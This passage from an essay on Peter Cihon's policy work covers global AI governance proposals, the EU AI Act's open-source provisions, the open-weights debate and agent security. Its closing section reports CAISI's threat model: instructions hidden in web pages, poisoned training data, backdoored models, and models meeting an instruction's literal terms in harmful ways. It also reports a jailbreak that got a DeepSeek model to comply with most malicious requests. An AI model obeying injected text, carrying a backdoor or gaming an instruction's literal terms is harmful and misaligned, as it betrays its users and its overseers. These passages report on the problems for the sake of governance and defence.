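The plan offers a way to combine strict rules with broad membership. A small group of states could start with strict rules, and others would then join to keep trading with it. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. But the threat of a trade ban works only if the founding group includes large markets, and a ban would become very expensive as AI spreads into the production of ordinary goods. The plan also leaves out military AI, where Cihon, Maas and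 Kemp saw some of the clearest failures of governance in their 2020 paper.

Maas continued to study the options in *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), which sorts existing proposals into seven models, including bodies that build scientific consensus, coordinate policy, enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. Separating these functions changes the choice between one institution and many, because a single scientific panel could coexist with several regulators.

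Others have preferred to improve the patchwork. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people had come to expect overlapping institutions instead of one. A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative cites the 2020 paper to support a G20 coordinating committee for AI, with a more formal structure than the G20 has for other subjects. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) defends networked governance by citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries, which governments, private groups and civil society managed together. However, those resources are mostly local and their users can often see who is taking too much, while rival AI labs on different continents are harder to observe.

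Researchers have also begun the sort of mapping the 2020 paper recommended. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues of more than a hundred institutions. It found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only weak specialisation by function. Weak specialisation suggests that the institutions duplicate work, which supports the efficiency argument for centralisation, but it doesn't show that they contradict one another.

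Using software to compare documents may be less reliable than Cihon and his co-authors hoped. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps the language of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China and concludes that the three govern different things, even when they all speak of "AI safety". Software that compares wording could therefore find agreement where there is none. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the idea of a regime complex. The idea fits commercial AI, where standards bodies and regulators overlap, but military AI programmes and export controls belong to opposing security blocs with no common problem to solve.

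Chesterman makes the objection about power most directly, in a review of Maas's 2025 book on the architecture of global AI governance. Maas often writes of what "we" should do, but Chesterman points out that states and AI companies have different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose. He argues that major institutional change usually follows a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War. The 2020 paper had raised the same difficulty, but its six considerations compare structures without explaining why a powerful state would agree to any of them.

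### The UN panel and the call for a global framework

The UN now has a scientific panel close to the one that Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's 40 members for three-year terms, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A separate forum where every country can discuss the subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July 2026.

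Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists elements he wanted in it, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The six considerations from 2020 help to judge both the panel and the proposed framework.

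The best argument for working through the UN is that it includes countries that other AI initiatives leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. According to Chesterman, the UN estimated in 2024 that only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. A shared panel also saves poorer countries the cost of assembling their own experts.

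The UN's political power over AI is much weaker. The panel can publish evidence but cannot bind a state or a company, and the United States, home to most of the leading labs, voted against its appointment. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that AI companies must be accountable for their products, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems. National regulators would have to enforce those baselines unless states authorized a new body to do so.

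A year is very little time, since the UN needed about 17 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to appointing an advisory panel, and a framework with independent oversight is more contentious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see it through. States could meet the deadline by making the framework voluntary, but that would sacrifice depth for breadth, as negotiators did in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. States have shown little sign of wanting more. Chesterman writes that when they discussed AI at the UN in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution.

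Governments also have many other venues. France leads the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. A small group can therefore produce a shallow agreement too. allAfrica reports that by the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. He wanted market access to depend on accepting the Call's principles, which would give it some of the force that Trager and colleagues had in mind.

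In September 2026 Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue includes the two countries whose agreement matters most for advanced AI, but no others.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, open to any sovereign state. Guey and colleagues see it as an attempt by a dissatisfied power to compete with Western-led bodies. In June 2026 they scored its formal structure one out of five, because it still lacked basics such as a budget and voting rules. If the organization develops, countries could play it off against the UN, though it might win support from developing countries that the Western-led bodies have neglected.

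The UN panel may be most useful for coordination, because all these groups can use its findings without joining a common treaty. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", and he wanted them to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. If the Paris Call's signatories and the US-China dialogue adopted compatible methods, the patchwork would be organising itself, as the 2020 paper considered possible. If each group tests for different dangers and keeps its results private, the case for a central body will be stronger, but increased rivalry will also make one harder to create.

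## Policy work at GitHub: open-source AI, the EU AI Act and AI agents

At GitHub, Cihon worked on laws that legislators were already drafting. He came to focus mainly on whether someone who publishes part of an AI system for free should have the same duties as a company that sells a finished system.

### What Cihon signed and what GitHub issued

In an early post for GitHub, Cihon recommended open source and open standards to governments concerned about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology their countries depend on. In another, he warned that governments that overlook digital infrastructure may accidentally endanger open-source collaboration. His three posts on AI introduce the coalition paper on the AI Act, a filing to a US agency about open weights, and a workshop on responsible practice.

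Cihon signed the posts but not the documents behind them. The coalition paper is in the names of six organisations, and the US filing is in GitHub's name. Other GitHub staff also spoke for the company, including its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, who told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt open-source developers.

GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* mentions two joint efforts in 2023. In the spring, while Parliament was finishing its position on the AI Act, GitHub and a coalition that included its co-authors on a later coalition paper sent EU lawmakers a letter asking for improvements. That paper came out on 26 July, after Parliament had voted, and made detailed suggestions for the final negotiation.

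### Why the coalition feared product rules

EU product law applies when someone places a product on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the AI Act, defines this as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the coalition worried that uploading a component to a public repository would subject a volunteer to rules written for manufacturers.

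Open-source software had largely avoided this problem. Its licences disclaim liability, and a company that builds free code into a product takes responsibility for the result. The coalition noted that two EU laws then in preparation, on cybersecurity and product liability, divided responsibility this way, and it wanted the AI Act to do the same. Large technology companies owned only two of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, while individuals owned nine and academic groups and start-ups together owned nine.

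Parliament's text already contained much of what the coalition wanted. Its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting a law but are not binding) stated that developing components together or hosting them in an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. But the last sentence of Article 2(5e) excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption, and Article 28b imposed the same duties on all foundation model developers.

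The coalition went through that list and explained which duties a volunteer project could not meet:

- A quality management system needs a finished product to aim at and staff who know the law.
- Developers who borrow time on someone else's computers cannot measure the energy they use.
- Keeping records for ten years requires an organisation that lasts that long. EleutherAI, one of the six signatories, had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

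EleutherAI gave the example of Pythia, a family of language models it had released along with many partly trained versions so that researchers could study how a model changes during training. It read Parliament's text as requiring separate documentation, testing and reporting for each of more than 5,000 versions.

### The five requests and the final Act

The coalition made five requests. The table compares them with the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

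| Request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | The articles contain no definition. Recital 103 describes open-source components as software and data, including models. | Granted in part |
| Exempt collaborative development and public repositories | Article 2(12) exempts some open-source systems. Article 25(4) exempts open-source components, except general-purpose models, from one duty to help manufacturers. | Granted in part |
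| Involve open-source developers in the AI Office's work | The Act provides for an AI Office and an advisory forum, but reserves no seat for open source. | Granted in part |
| Allow limited testing in real-world conditions | Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt research, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing. Article 60 permits tests of high-risk systems under a formal plan. | Mostly refused |
| Set proportionate duties for foundation models | Article 53(2) lifts two of four main duties from open-source models. Only models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. | Largely granted |

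Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act, except those that are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties under Article 50. The Act imposes few duties on any other kind of system, so the exemption frees open-source developers from very little. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption surprisingly limited in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

The research exemptions are also narrow. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for science, and Article 2(8) covers research before a product reaches the market. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that neither clearly covers publication, although machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models. Public demonstrations create another difficulty because adding an interface can turn a model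 into an AI system. The coalition had wanted the Act to allow such demonstrations so that people without technical skills could also look for faults.

The coalition did best on foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties but not the others, because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it (Recital 104).

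The final Act was more lenient on documentation for open-source developers than the coalition had requested. The coalition had offered to accept technical documentation, data governance and risk assessment as baseline duties for every foundation model on the market, with heavier duties above a threshold. The Act has a similar upper tier. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose systemic risk, and it does not exempt open-source models above that threshold.

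These matches do not show that the coalition changed the law. Parliament had written several of the open-source provisions before the paper appeared, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* mentions the company's work "to secure an improved AI Act", but offers no evidence that this work affected the text.

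The July 2026 amendments changed little for open source. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not change Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 2(12) on these points. It reworded Article 25(4) but kept the exemption for open-source components and the exception for general-purpose models. It also extended real-world testing to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated product, which helps manufacturers more than volunteers.

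### One volunteer under both texts

A volunteer might train a language model on donated computing time and upload the weights to GitHub for anyone to use. Under Parliament's text, the model would have counted as a foundation model if it was general enough, and the volunteer would have needed a quality management system, energy records and documentation kept for ten years. The recital on open repositories might have given the volunteer a defence, but Article 2(5e) supported the opposite reading.

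Under the final Act, the size of the model matters. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

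6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22

This is less than a quarter of the threshold. A volunteer with a model of that size would probably have no duties as a general-purpose provider, and EleutherAI would not have to document thousands of Pythia versions separately.

A larger model would qualify for the open-source exemption if it met the European Commission's (2025) three conditions on the licence, the absence of monetisation, and public access to the weights and to information on the model's architecture and use. The volunteer would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Someone who only adapts another developer's model usually needs neither. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that a person who modifies a model may become its provider if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The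 guidelines aren't binding, but the AI Office bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

It is unclear whether the upload places the model on the market. Wernick and Meding think it may, because the Act's idea of commercial activity is broad and can include professional work at a non-profit institution. But they cite the Commission's general guide to product law, which does not treat occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial. A lone volunteer therefore has a better defence than a university laboratory that publishes models regularly.

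If the volunteer adds a public chatbot, Article 50 may require a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. If a company uses the model to screen job applicants, the company must meet the high-risk rules. Article 25(4) also calls for a written agreement between the company and the model's supplier, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The article doesn't specify how a volunteer could make such an agreement with a company that only downloads the model.

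### The US filing and the debate over open weights

The AI Act regulates both systems and models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. In its 2024 response, GitHub argued that governments should concentrate on systems.

GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*, which Cihon signed, summarises the company's filing. GitHub argued that the software around a model can expand or limit what it does, so a regulator who looks only at the model may misjudge the danger. It also argued that restricting models would block more beneficial use than criminal use. It concluded that "current evidence does not support government restrictions on sharing AI models" and asked governments to regulate high-risk systems and prepare for abuse.

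NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but also too little to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act, including by restricting access to some models. GitHub got the immediate outcome it wanted, but NTIA did not accept that models were the wrong thing to regulate.

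The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Cihon had written his 2019 report, had published the opposing case in September 2023. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the weights back. Seger's co-authors included Jonas Schuett, who had written both 2021 papers with Cihon.

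Seger and colleagues also questioned the comparison with ordinary software. When someone finds a bug in open-source code, maintainers can usually fix it and users can install the update. A dangerous ability in a model is harder to remove, and a malicious user has no reason to install the update. Seger and colleagues suggested giving selected researchers access or releasing a model in stages, which would preserve some of the benefits of openness.

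This is a serious problem for GitHub's focus on systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can demand proof that the whole system is safe, but a criminal who downloads a model builds the surrounding software privately. Regulators can punish the crime afterwards, if they find the culprit. GitHub's answer depends on how much a model adds to what criminals can already do. That was a reasonable basis for opposing restrictions in 2024, but how much a model adds can change with each more capable release.

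GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a workshop on how to divide responsibilities for open models. The 2024 report from the workshop gives separate guidance to those who build, host, adapt or offer these models. The guidance is useful to organisations that want to act responsibly, but it does not stop deliberate misuse.

A dataset published by LAION, a non-profit member of the coalition, shows a benefit and a drawback of openness. The coalition paper describes how a reporter investigated an app that produced sexualised pictures of women. Because the training dataset was public, the reporter could find images in it that encouraged this behaviour. In December 2023, five months after the paper, Stanford researchers found that the same dataset linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it.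 Outsiders could discover the problem only because the dataset was public, but people had already copied it and trained models on it.

Newer research weakens the claim that safeguards on open models are always easy to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about dangerous biology before training their models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 further training steps. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so the method offers only partial protection.

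Not all developers take such care. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Trump administration had encouraged open-source and open-weight AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

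The EU has since applied the system-based approach to a specific harm. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also ban systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has built in reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, which mentions open-source releases, a provider's duty to correct later misuse depends on how it released the system. Open-source developers therefore have to take precautions before release, but their duties afterwards take into account that nobody can recall every copy.

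GitHub also has a commercial interest here, because an exemption for public repositories protects its platform as well as the volunteers who use it. This may help explain why the coalition paper describes the benefits of openness at length but hardly discusses deliberate misuse. However, not all of GitHub's interests favour open models, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, which could benefit from limits on free competitors. The practical obstacles EleutherAI described would also exist regardless of who pointed them out.

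### Measuring the autonomy of AI agents

GitHub claimed that the software around a model determines much of what the model can do, which raised the research problem of how to judge that software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues tried to judge it by reading an agent's code without running it. They defined autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight.

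Reading code is cheaper than testing an agent and carries no risk that the agent will do damage during the test. The researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for creating agents. Three of them rated each application as low, medium or high on five attributes. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of ratings on which the raters agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

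| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications rated highest | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the interaction | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
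| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. But the raters agreed least about actions, and an agent's risk is hard to assess without knowing what it can do. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so a reviewer may miss abilities that come from outside AutoGen.

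The ratings for human oversight are also less precise than they seem. One agent may ask for approval after every mouse click, while another asks only after trying several ways to find information. Code inspection can identify both kinds of request, but it cannot show whether users understand what they are approving, or reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent interacts with real people and websites.

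Cihon and his co-authors concluded that default settings matter because developers often kept the ones AutoGen provided. This suggests that changing the defaults in one framework could be an easy way to make many applications safer. The scores only partly support the conclusion about defaults. AutoGen runs code in an isolated container by default, yet seven of the ten applications received the highest rating for environment. The sample is also too small to represent agents in general. The researchers proposed using AI to rate all open-source AutoGen applications and comparing the results with tests of running agents.

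### CAISI's work on agent security

In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information that named Cihon as its contact and covered many of the same features. CAISI asked how to restrict an agent's environment, when a human should approve its actions, how to monitor it and how to undo its mistakes. It also asked whether model developers' documentation differs between open-source and closed models. The notice is an official document, and Cihon's name on it does not show which parts he wrote.

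The request covered the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, and CAISI described three sources of danger. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, or tamper with the data used to train its model. Someone may build a backdoor into the model. Or a model that nobody has tampered with may pursue the wrong goal, for example by meeting the literal terms of an instruction in a harmful way. CAISI excluded chatbots that do not act on their own and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

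Comments were due by 9 March 2026. In February, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Common protocols make it easier for agents to access more services, but security researchers want to limit that access. Agent standards will have to reconcile these aims, for instance by letting a service check whom an agent represents and what that person has authorised it to do.
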